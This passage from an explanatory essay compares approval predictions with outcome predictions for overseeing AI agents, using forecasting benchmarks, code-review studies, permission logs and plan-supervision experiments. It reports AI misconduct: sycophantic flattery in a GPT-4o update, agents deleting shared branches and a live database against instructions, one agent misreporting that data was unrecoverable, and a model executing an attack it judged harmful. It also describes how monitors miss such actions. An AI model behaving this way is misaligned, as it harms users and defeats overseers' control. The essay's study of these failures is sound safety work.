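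Both teams suggest using their forecasters to reward AI systems that generate research ideas. That would bring back the selection problem described earlier, which these tests don't measure because nobody wrote the ideas to score well with the forecaster. Wen and colleagues did test for some biases that could be exploited. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas made little difference, but the forecaster slightly favored longer descriptions. They also used a language model to suggest other features that the forecaster might rely on. Across 289 of these features, the forecaster's average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one.

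### Choosing between safety proposals

Models need past results to learn to forecast new ones, and some research produces no results for years. For example, nobody can yet test proposals for making future AI systems safe on those systems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measures how well models predict approval, using pairs of AI safety proposals and experienced researchers' preferences between them.

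Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, with four rating each proposal. The researchers first rated alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

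To estimate human performance, the team compared these answers with ratings from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first researcher, and found 77% agreement. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%. But these were unusually clear cases. When the team compared preferences from before the discussions, without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, so most proposals didn't have a stable expert verdict for a model to predict.

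Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know of relevant earlier work. The first kind of disagreement is about probabilities (B in the notation used earlier), and the second is mostly about values. Results could settle the disagreements about facts, but a test based on preferences counts them the same way as disagreements about values.

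The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. Fable 5's accuracy was 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. The two figures imply that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An approval predictor can therefore do much worse than guessing if it consistently applies a standard that the evaluators don't use.

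*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI judges of scientific proposals. Their rankings matched a human panel's less closely than individual human reviewers' rankings did. A judge could also give scores close to the panel's average and still get the order wrong, and an agent that chooses between actions relies on the order.

Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Both the people and the models might have done better with more effort. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 had done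 little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More reasoning did help Fable 5 in the team's own tests, where it scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest.

A low score on *TASTE* doesn't show that a model would be bad at research. The test compares a model's single judgement about a whole proposal with a person's preference. A researcher can learn from one experiment before choosing the next, so a poor first guess may not matter much.

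A model could be excellent at finding out what works but poor at predicting what experts will like, just as the best player in the earlier card-sorting test was poor at predicting human players. Likewise, a model that matched the researchers on *TASTE* might be no better than they are at recognising which proposals would succeed.

Evaluators agree much more when they can see a result. For *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), reviewers compared two options after learning the outcome, and 170 of their 172 clear judgements supported the option the researchers had labelled better. The researchers had kept only questions on which a panel of judges was unanimous, which explains part of this agreement. The result still contrasts usefully with the 53% agreement on safety proposals, for which no outcomes existed.

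### Code that passes its tests

In programming, the measured result is often available within minutes, and human approval can be the stricter standard. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. An AI agent proposes a change to a project's code, and automated tests determine whether the change solves the problem. Maintainers of such projects normally read a proposed change before merging it into the official version.

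*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the results of SWE-bench's tests with maintainers' decisions on pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that this proportion ranged from half to two-thirds, depending on the model that wrote the changes.

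Maintainers sometimes reject good code, so METR also gave them changes written by people and used these as a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maintainers accept 70% of the human changes and 35% of an agent's. The agent's adjusted score is then

0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

The finding that roughly half of the passing changes were unacceptable already includes this kind of adjustment. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, daily.dev's summary of the study, reports an average gap of 24 percentage points between the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates.

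The rejections only partly reflect a conflict between approval and outcomes. Some changes broke unrelated code, and others didn't properly solve the original problem. The tests missed these bad outcomes, so in those cases the maintainers predicted outcomes better than the tests did. Other changes worked but were badly written. Poor code can make later changes slower and riskier, so a maintainer who rejects it may be forecasting problems over the next few years, which current tests can't check. The maintainer may also simply dislike the style. The study can't separate useful forecasts from matters of taste, because nobody merged the rejected changes and tracked what happened.

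An approval predictor trained on maintainers' decisions could therefore provide information that an outcome predictor trained on test results would lack. Tests often don't measure an important consequence of a code change, and an experienced maintainer may notice it. In the storage deletion, by contrast, the evaluator approved because they didn't know about an important consequence.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and such tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. An agent trained only to pass them would learn to imitate details of the original change that don't matter to users. A maintainer who read the code could recognise the alternative as correct.

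The agents in the METR study had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and revise the code. The researchers therefore don't treat the rejection rate as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

Even so, a gap between benchmark scores and experts' standards remained in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

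## Records from deployed systems: user ratings, permission requests and incidents

Companies that run AI systems collect far more data on human approval than any experiment can. Chatbot users rate responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who work with coding agents allow or refuse the agents' commands. These judgements are about real situations, but the records rarely show what happened next.

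### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

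OpenAI published two explanations within days. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to relying too heavily on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and testing in more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

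Some invented scores show how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a quarter of the total, the scores are

honest: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75

flattering: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.675

and if they make up half,

honest: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70

flattering: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75

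Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to user ratings would both look safe when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter users.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI followed the users' ratings despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

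The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was built on. A model that learns to please users in a way that is bad for them will do well on a test of whether it pleases them. The expert testers were also giving foresight approval, but they had a different K, in the earlier notation, because they had spent a long time talking to the model and knew the company's written standards for it, which discourage sycophancy.

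OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days of completing the rollout, because flattery is visible in the conversation. Harm from advice that people follow months later would be much harder to spot. Neither of the company's accounts measures what happened to people who took the model's advice. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which would bring its feedback closer to hindsight approval.

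### Ratings before and after people act

Anthropic has looked for signs of what users did after talking to its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could plausibly do this. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them, or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

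To estimate how common such conversations are, the researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe category was potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

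The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share in the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

| What was at risk | Thumbs-up rate when the potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
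|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| The user's own value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions that fit the user's values | Above average | Well below average |

The last two rows resemble the shopping experiments with RLHS, in which people gave a misleading assistant good ratings until they learned what they had bought. But Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than the same people before and after they acted. The signs they used to identify harm often included regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Some of the drop in approval therefore comes from how they identified harm.

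The first row is more troubling for hindsight approval. Users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, rated the conversations well, presumably because most of them still held the belief. Hindsight helps only if the evaluator finds out what happened. The RLHS researchers told the customers what had happened, but nobody corrects a user who falsely believes that their colleagues are spying on them.

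Anthropic points out in its summary of the study that people who leave ratings may also differ from other users. They are more likely to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. A single rating covers the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked. There is also no record of how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and used a reward model to pick the best. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as the candidates overall. An approval predictor with broader training can therefore avoid the bias in raw user ratings, but this one did not make disempowering replies noticeably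 rarer. The program that classified the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect in either direction is hard to rule out.

### Flattery in controlled experiments

Experiments can show whether flattering advice changes what people do, because researchers control who receives it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

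They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not.

| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" with flattering advice | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
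|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the warmth of the reply | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 43% | 21% |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | 25% | 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering models more and were more inclined to use them again. Neither a cold, machine-like style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI system reduced the effect. Participants also rated flattering and unflattering replies as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

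A model trained on these participants' approval ratings would have learned to flatter. An outcome predictor trained on whether people made peace with each other might have taught it not to flatter, but Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actual apologies. Their standard for who was wrong came from Reddit users' votes, which are also a form of approval. No one independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel that they had nothing to apologise for.

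### Permission as a judgement and permission as a habit

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before each command it ran or file it changed. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

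A high approval rate for permission requests doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. An approval is a considered judgement if the same person would have refused a dangerous command, but it provides almost no information about the action if they would have clicked yes to almost anything out of habit.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. They may also have been less careful because the code wasn't their own.

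These figures give a rough idea of how little a click is worth. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then

(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) = 0.00089

Asking permission would have reduced the danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.89 in 1,000.

Such clicks are also poor training data, because a model that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time. Decisions about plans are much more informative, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may reject many of those because they want a different feature or design, not because the plan is dangerous, but they are clearly reading them.

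Many users have stopped giving permission case by case. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. These users have approved actions the agent hasn't yet proposed, and K contains nothing about those actions.

### An automated evaluator

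Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a replacement for many permission requests. A second language model checks each potentially risky action, blocks those it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest go ahead. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans.

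The checker estimates both what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. In the earlier storage example, describing the data as "orphaned" wouldn't help. The checker also doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so if the agent had read an access log that mentioned the payroll program, the checker wouldn't have that information.

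When Anthropic also gave the checker the explanations and results, the checker got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the checker needed evidence of what the user wanted as well as an estimate of the consequences.

In early tests, the checker blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly predicted the dangerous outcome but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

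In the later experiment, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its 1,053 testers. These included 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected six that the checker had missed. This supports using the checker to replace inattentive approval, but not careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

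Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and another model graded the harm.

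### What developers look at instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers configured the agent in advance, planned tasks with it and reviewed the finished work, but rarely watched it while it worked. Most had divided the work into small tasks, so there was often little to watch.

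The developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Some approved the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others skimmed the agent's own summary. They also tended to trust the agent more in areas they knew less about. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit", but careful reading doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge.

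Dhanorkar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, see these shortcuts as sensible responses to having too much to review. Developers were often stricter when more was at stake. One said he read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations. The interviews relied on developers' own accounts of what they do, and 12 of the 17 developers also worked at Microsoft. Still, the developers' attention to plans fits Anthropic's finding that users push back on plans far more often than on individual commands.

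*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents also makes people worse at overseeing them. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, yet still has to take over when something unusual happens.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could feed back into training. A tired user might approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will produce more such summaries, which people will check even less carefully. No experiment in their paper demonstrates this loop. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study shows that people become less vigilant within a session, but not that they lose their skills over months. The GPT-4o update is closer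 to the proposed loop, because OpenAI rewarded the model for users' immediate approval and it became more agreeable.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of oversight, for example by planting known errors and seeing whether people catch them, as Anthropic did. Employers could also check whether people spend longer on more complicated actions and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that this is a kind of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their scores instead of their judgement.

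### "Clean up old branches"

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which agents misbehaved. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project's code. Developers usually have some branches on their own computers and others, called remote branches, on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern in their names and deleted them.

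The user had permitted a clean-up, and the agent had enough access to delete branches from the server. Nobody had specified whether "old branches" included the shared ones, or how old a branch had to be. Anthropic classes the case as a misinterpreted instruction and says the user may have meant only the local branches. It doesn't say in its account whether the user clicked to allow the deletion, what the branches contained or whether anyone recovered them.

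The agent could have predicted with near certainty that the command would remove branches from the server, since that is what the command does. It could also have foreseen that a pattern in the names might not separate abandoned work from current work. The user knew which branches the request referred to, and the colleagues who had created the others knew whether they still needed them, but the agent acted without asking any of them. Showing the user a list of the branches and asking which ones to delete would have resolved most of the uncertainty.

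An approval predictor that saw only the request might well have predicted that the user would approve. An outcome predictor could have predicted that the branches would disappear, but not whether anyone would mind. Anthropic's checker is supposed to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. That rule doesn't depend on accurately predicting approval or outcomes, because uncertainty about what the user wants is a reason to block the action.

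Dhanorkar and colleagues cite a better-known case from July 2025, in which an agent made by the company Replit erased a live database. The agent's user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing without his permission, so his disapproval would have been easy to predict. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it, which means the agent's forecast of the outcome was also wrong. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones, which limits the damage whatever an agent predicts.

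An agent may still take an action that it can identify as wrong. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. It reported in October 2026 that the model often labeled such an attack harmful when asked separately, yet still carried it out.

### What the logs leave out

These logs have the same gap as the bail records, because nobody learns what a blocked action would have caused. If a log shows 100 blocked deletions, all of them might have been disastrous, or all harmless. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by using clearly dangerous commands, so it didn't test actions that look routine but cause harm later, such as a deletion that breaks the payroll after several months.

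Incident logs have another bias, because they contain only incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases of agents overstepping came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If people tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the log will contain few examples of it, and a checker tuned on the log may miss it too.

The logs also don't show what the person who approved an action would have decided after an hour with the relevant files. That decision would be much closer to the approval that Christiano wanted Arthur to predict. A company could find out by adopting part of his 2016 proposal and having people carefully review a small random sample of actions. If reviewers examined 200 out of 10,000 approved actions and would have refused six, the company could estimate that about 3% of its approvals were mistakes, with a plausible range of roughly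 1% to 6%.

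## Tests of checking an agent's plan before it acts

A company can audit a sample of approved actions to learn how often it approves mistakes, but the audit comes too late to save anything an agent has already deleted. Reviewing the plan before the agent acts can prevent the loss. The reviewer can predict whether a person would approve the plan, predict the plan's effects and score them, show a person the predicted effects and ask for approval, or run the plan in a copy of the environment.

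### Four reviews of one plan

Suppose a retailer's agent proposes to delete 2,000 duplicate customer records, which would save $3,000 in duplicate mailings. The data manager who has to approve the plan doesn't know about two side effects. The database automatically deletes any order attached to a deleted record, and 40 of the duplicates have open orders worth $200 each. An outside repair firm also uses the old customer numbers to look up warranties. Over the next year it will turn away 25 customers, which will cost the retailer $400 each. The plan's true value is

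3,000 − 40 × 200 − 25 × 400 = −15,000

A model that predicts the manager's approval returns +3,000 because the manager thinks the plan is worth that much, so the agent goes ahead.

An outcome predictor with access to the database's rules might estimate a 90% chance of losing the orders. The plan would then score 3,000 − 0.9 × 8,000 = −4,200, which is low enough to block it, even though the predictor has no data about the repair firm.

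If the manager reads the same forecast, they will probably refuse too. A person can also supply facts that the predictor lacks. For example, reading that 2,000 customer numbers will stop working might remind the manager of the repair firm.

Running the deletion on a copy of the database shows that 40 orders go missing, and this count replaces the 90% figure. But the copy doesn't include the repair firm, so the test can't show how the deletion would affect the warranties.

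The agent now revises its plan to move each order to the customer's remaining record before deleting the duplicate. The forecast and the copy both show no problems and a value of +3,000, but the plan is still worth −7,000 because of the repair firm. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) describes agents that similarly use simulated results to revise a whole sequence of actions before carrying out any of them. Revision removes the problems that a simulation can show, so any problems left in a plan that passes are likely to be ones the simulation cannot show.

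| Review | What it can correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's approval | The person's inconsistency from one case to the next | The person's wrong probabilities and overlooked effects |
| Predict the effects and score them | Wrong probabilities and overlooked effects, where the predictor has better information | Effects the predictor misses, and scores that leave out consent or honesty |
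| Show a person the predicted effects | The same errors, while letting the person object to the act itself | Effects missing from the forecast, and forecasts that the person skims or misreads |
| Run the plan in a copy | Wrong probabilities and overlooked effects, for everything the copy contains | Effects outside the copy or after the test ends, and results that nobody checks properly |

MONA's six ways of producing approval partly overlap with these methods of checking plans, but in MONA the agent learns from the approval. A review that only allows or blocks a plan gives the agent less opportunity to learn how to exploit the review, unless developers later train the agent on which plans passed.

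### Supervising irreversible actions

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether an AI supervisor can prevent another agent's mistakes. The agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Before each irreversible action (issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting the stock or declaring the task finished), the supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action. It could intervene once per run, by replacing the pending action with another. It didn't know whether the run would end in failure, and it couldn't send the agent any advice.

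To test whether an intervention helped, the researchers restored the environment to the moment before it, carried out the replacement action and let the same agent continue. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds just by trying again. If four of the five corrected runs succeeded and one of the five uncorrected runs did, the intervention scored 60 points. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, down to the cent for refunds, so no person or model had to judge the result.

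The supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. On average, a run had 17 points at which the supervisor could intervene.

| Supervisor | Failing runs it let continue | Good runs it interrupted | Rise in success on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 62 (5%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 62 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 43.5 points |
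| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 of 62 (2%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 62 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 62 | 3 of 25 (12%) | 30.6 points |

The supervisors almost never missed a failing run, but even the best of them raised the agents' success rate by less than half. Recognising a failing run is evidently easier than finding the action that will save it. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in every failing run but prevented the fewest failures.

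Needless interventions did almost no damage, because the agents usually completed the task anyway. Canale and Soulis charged 5 points for each intervention to represent the interruption. That charge matters more when failures are rare. Suppose that only 5 runs in 100 would fail and that needless interventions do neither good nor harm. Over 100 runs, the totals for GPT-6 Luna would be

gain: 5 × 32.9 = 164.5

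cost: (5 + 0.32 × 95) × 5 = 177

so the retailer would be slightly better off without it. Gemini 3.8 Flash would gain about 228 points and cost only 62. The false-alarm rates come from just 25 runs, so the true rates could be quite different.

The researchers also gave four of the supervisors the full record of each failed run, told them that it had failed and asked for one correction at any step. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, 14.5 points more than when it supervised the same runs live. Each of the other three models did about as well with the full record as it had live.

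GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have improved with the full record because it placed its correction where the mistake was. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in early, and in 81% of failing runs it made the agent read something, such as a policy document, instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake later. Being able to choose any step doesn't explain the improvement, since 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections with the full record came at points where it could also have intervened live.

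Thirteen models diagnosed these past failures, and their agreement with each other was an imperfect guide to which models were right. Popular steps led to better repairs on average, 48.1 points compared with 30.5 for other steps. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them, though the models' repair scores were too close to establish a firm order.

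A correction that looks sensible can also do harm. In one run, the agent had to email a customer to say how much compensation they would receive. Nine models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead increased a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five attempts. It had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

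These results come from agents built on small models in one simulated company. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent in 41 of the 62 failing runs, yet it was also one of the two best supervisors, which suggests that a second look can help even when the same model does the checking. The researchers selected failures that the agents tended to repeat, and allowed only one correction. Every mistake showed up in the records by the end of the run, so the simulation had no case like the repair firm, whose customers start complaining months later.

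### Simulating an action's effects

A world model tries to predict what a pending action would do, which could help a supervisor make better decisions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict exactly how five text environments would respond to an agent's next action. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples, was right 77% of the time in a simulated household and 57% in an online shop. A much smaller 7-billion-parameter model reached 99.9% and 79% after training on tens of thousands of recorded runs. The responses of software tools were the hardest to predict. No model without this training ever got one exactly right, and the small trained model did so 49% of the time. Exact matching is a strict test, since a prediction can use different words and still be right about what matters.

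The errors accumulate when a model has to predict several steps, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If each step in the online shop had a 79% chance of being right and any error ruined the forecast, a five-step forecast would be right only

0.79⁵ = 31%

of the time. Plans made inside the simulation held up better than that. Li and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks in the simulated environments and then repeated the same actions in the real ones. In the shop, the agents succeeded 67% as often as they did when they worked in the real shop from the start. The figure was 91% to 96% in the household and two other environments with fixed rules. Presumably many errors, such as a wrong search result that the agent ignored, made no difference to the outcome.

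Models that predict images also drift. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) tested eight of them on sequences of nine actions, and consistency fell with every step. Most were below 75% after five or six steps, and the worst fell from about 90% to 30%. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the gap between simulated and real performance grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the error per step. Choosing plans by simulation makes this worse because the search again favours overrated options, a problem that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls "hallucinating value".

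One response, used in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), is to look only one step ahead. If every action the agent proposes looks bad, the system sends it the reasons for rejecting them and has it propose others, rather than making it pick the least bad one.

Agents have improved greatly since the first tests of this kind. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reports that the best agent in the original WebArena study completed 14% of its web tasks, and the best in the original OSWorld study completed about 12% of its desktop tasks. People completed 78% and 72%, respectively. By November 2026, an open model with 27 billion parameters could complete 66% of a revised set of the OSWorld tasks without any simulation, which leaves open how much simulation adds.

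Some studies found clear gains. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a world model to predict the next screen in Microsoft Office and found that comparing the predictions improved an agent's choices. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave web tutorials to a world model and reported relative improvements of up to 23.4% on a subset of OSWorld. But tutorials can help an agent without any simulation, and in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effects of tutorials and simulation.

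In the experiment, one copy of a model proposed three actions at each step and another copy chose one. Some of the choosing models saw text predictions of each action's results, while others saw the actual results. To get the actual results, the researchers saved the state of a virtual machine (a simulated computer), carried out each action, recorded the resulting screens and reset the machine. The table gives the share of 360 desktop tasks that the model Qwen3-VL-32B completed within 50 steps.

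| What the choosing model saw | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed actions only | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Predictions two steps ahead, as text | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real screens two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Giving the agent a tutorial added 10 points. A perfect view of the next two steps added 3.2 points without a tutorial and almost nothing with one. When the agent had a tutorial, text predictions made it perform worse because they were often wrong.

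Seeing the real future screens helped little. Nguyen and colleagues had another model classify 2,116 failures that occurred despite them. Most often, the agent thought it had finished a task when it hadn't. Next most often, the choosing model couldn't tell which option made progress, and it sometimes repeated an action that had already failed. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) likewise found that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misread its predictions.

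The models that made these choices all came from one family and had no special training in using forecasts, so better judges might gain more from them. Still, running a plan in a copy helps only if somebody or something reads the results correctly. A simple program could detect the retailer's lost orders by counting the orders before and after. Reading the results is harder when they are a screen full of text and nobody has specified what to look for.

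### Harm avoided

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that predicts an action's immediate result and its longer-term risks, and compares them with written safety policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and revises its action or its whole plan. In one example, an agent upgrades a computer's built-in version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

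Chen and colleagues ask a language model to describe the likely long-term impact without simulating the steps in between, because they consider long simulations unreliable when web pages change or attackers interfere.

| Test | Tasks that followed the policies, without → with the check | Tasks completed, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, desktop tasks | 87.0% → 99.0% | 22.0% → 35.0% |
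| WASP, web pages containing malicious instructions | 54.8% → 97.6% | 63.1% → 97.6% |

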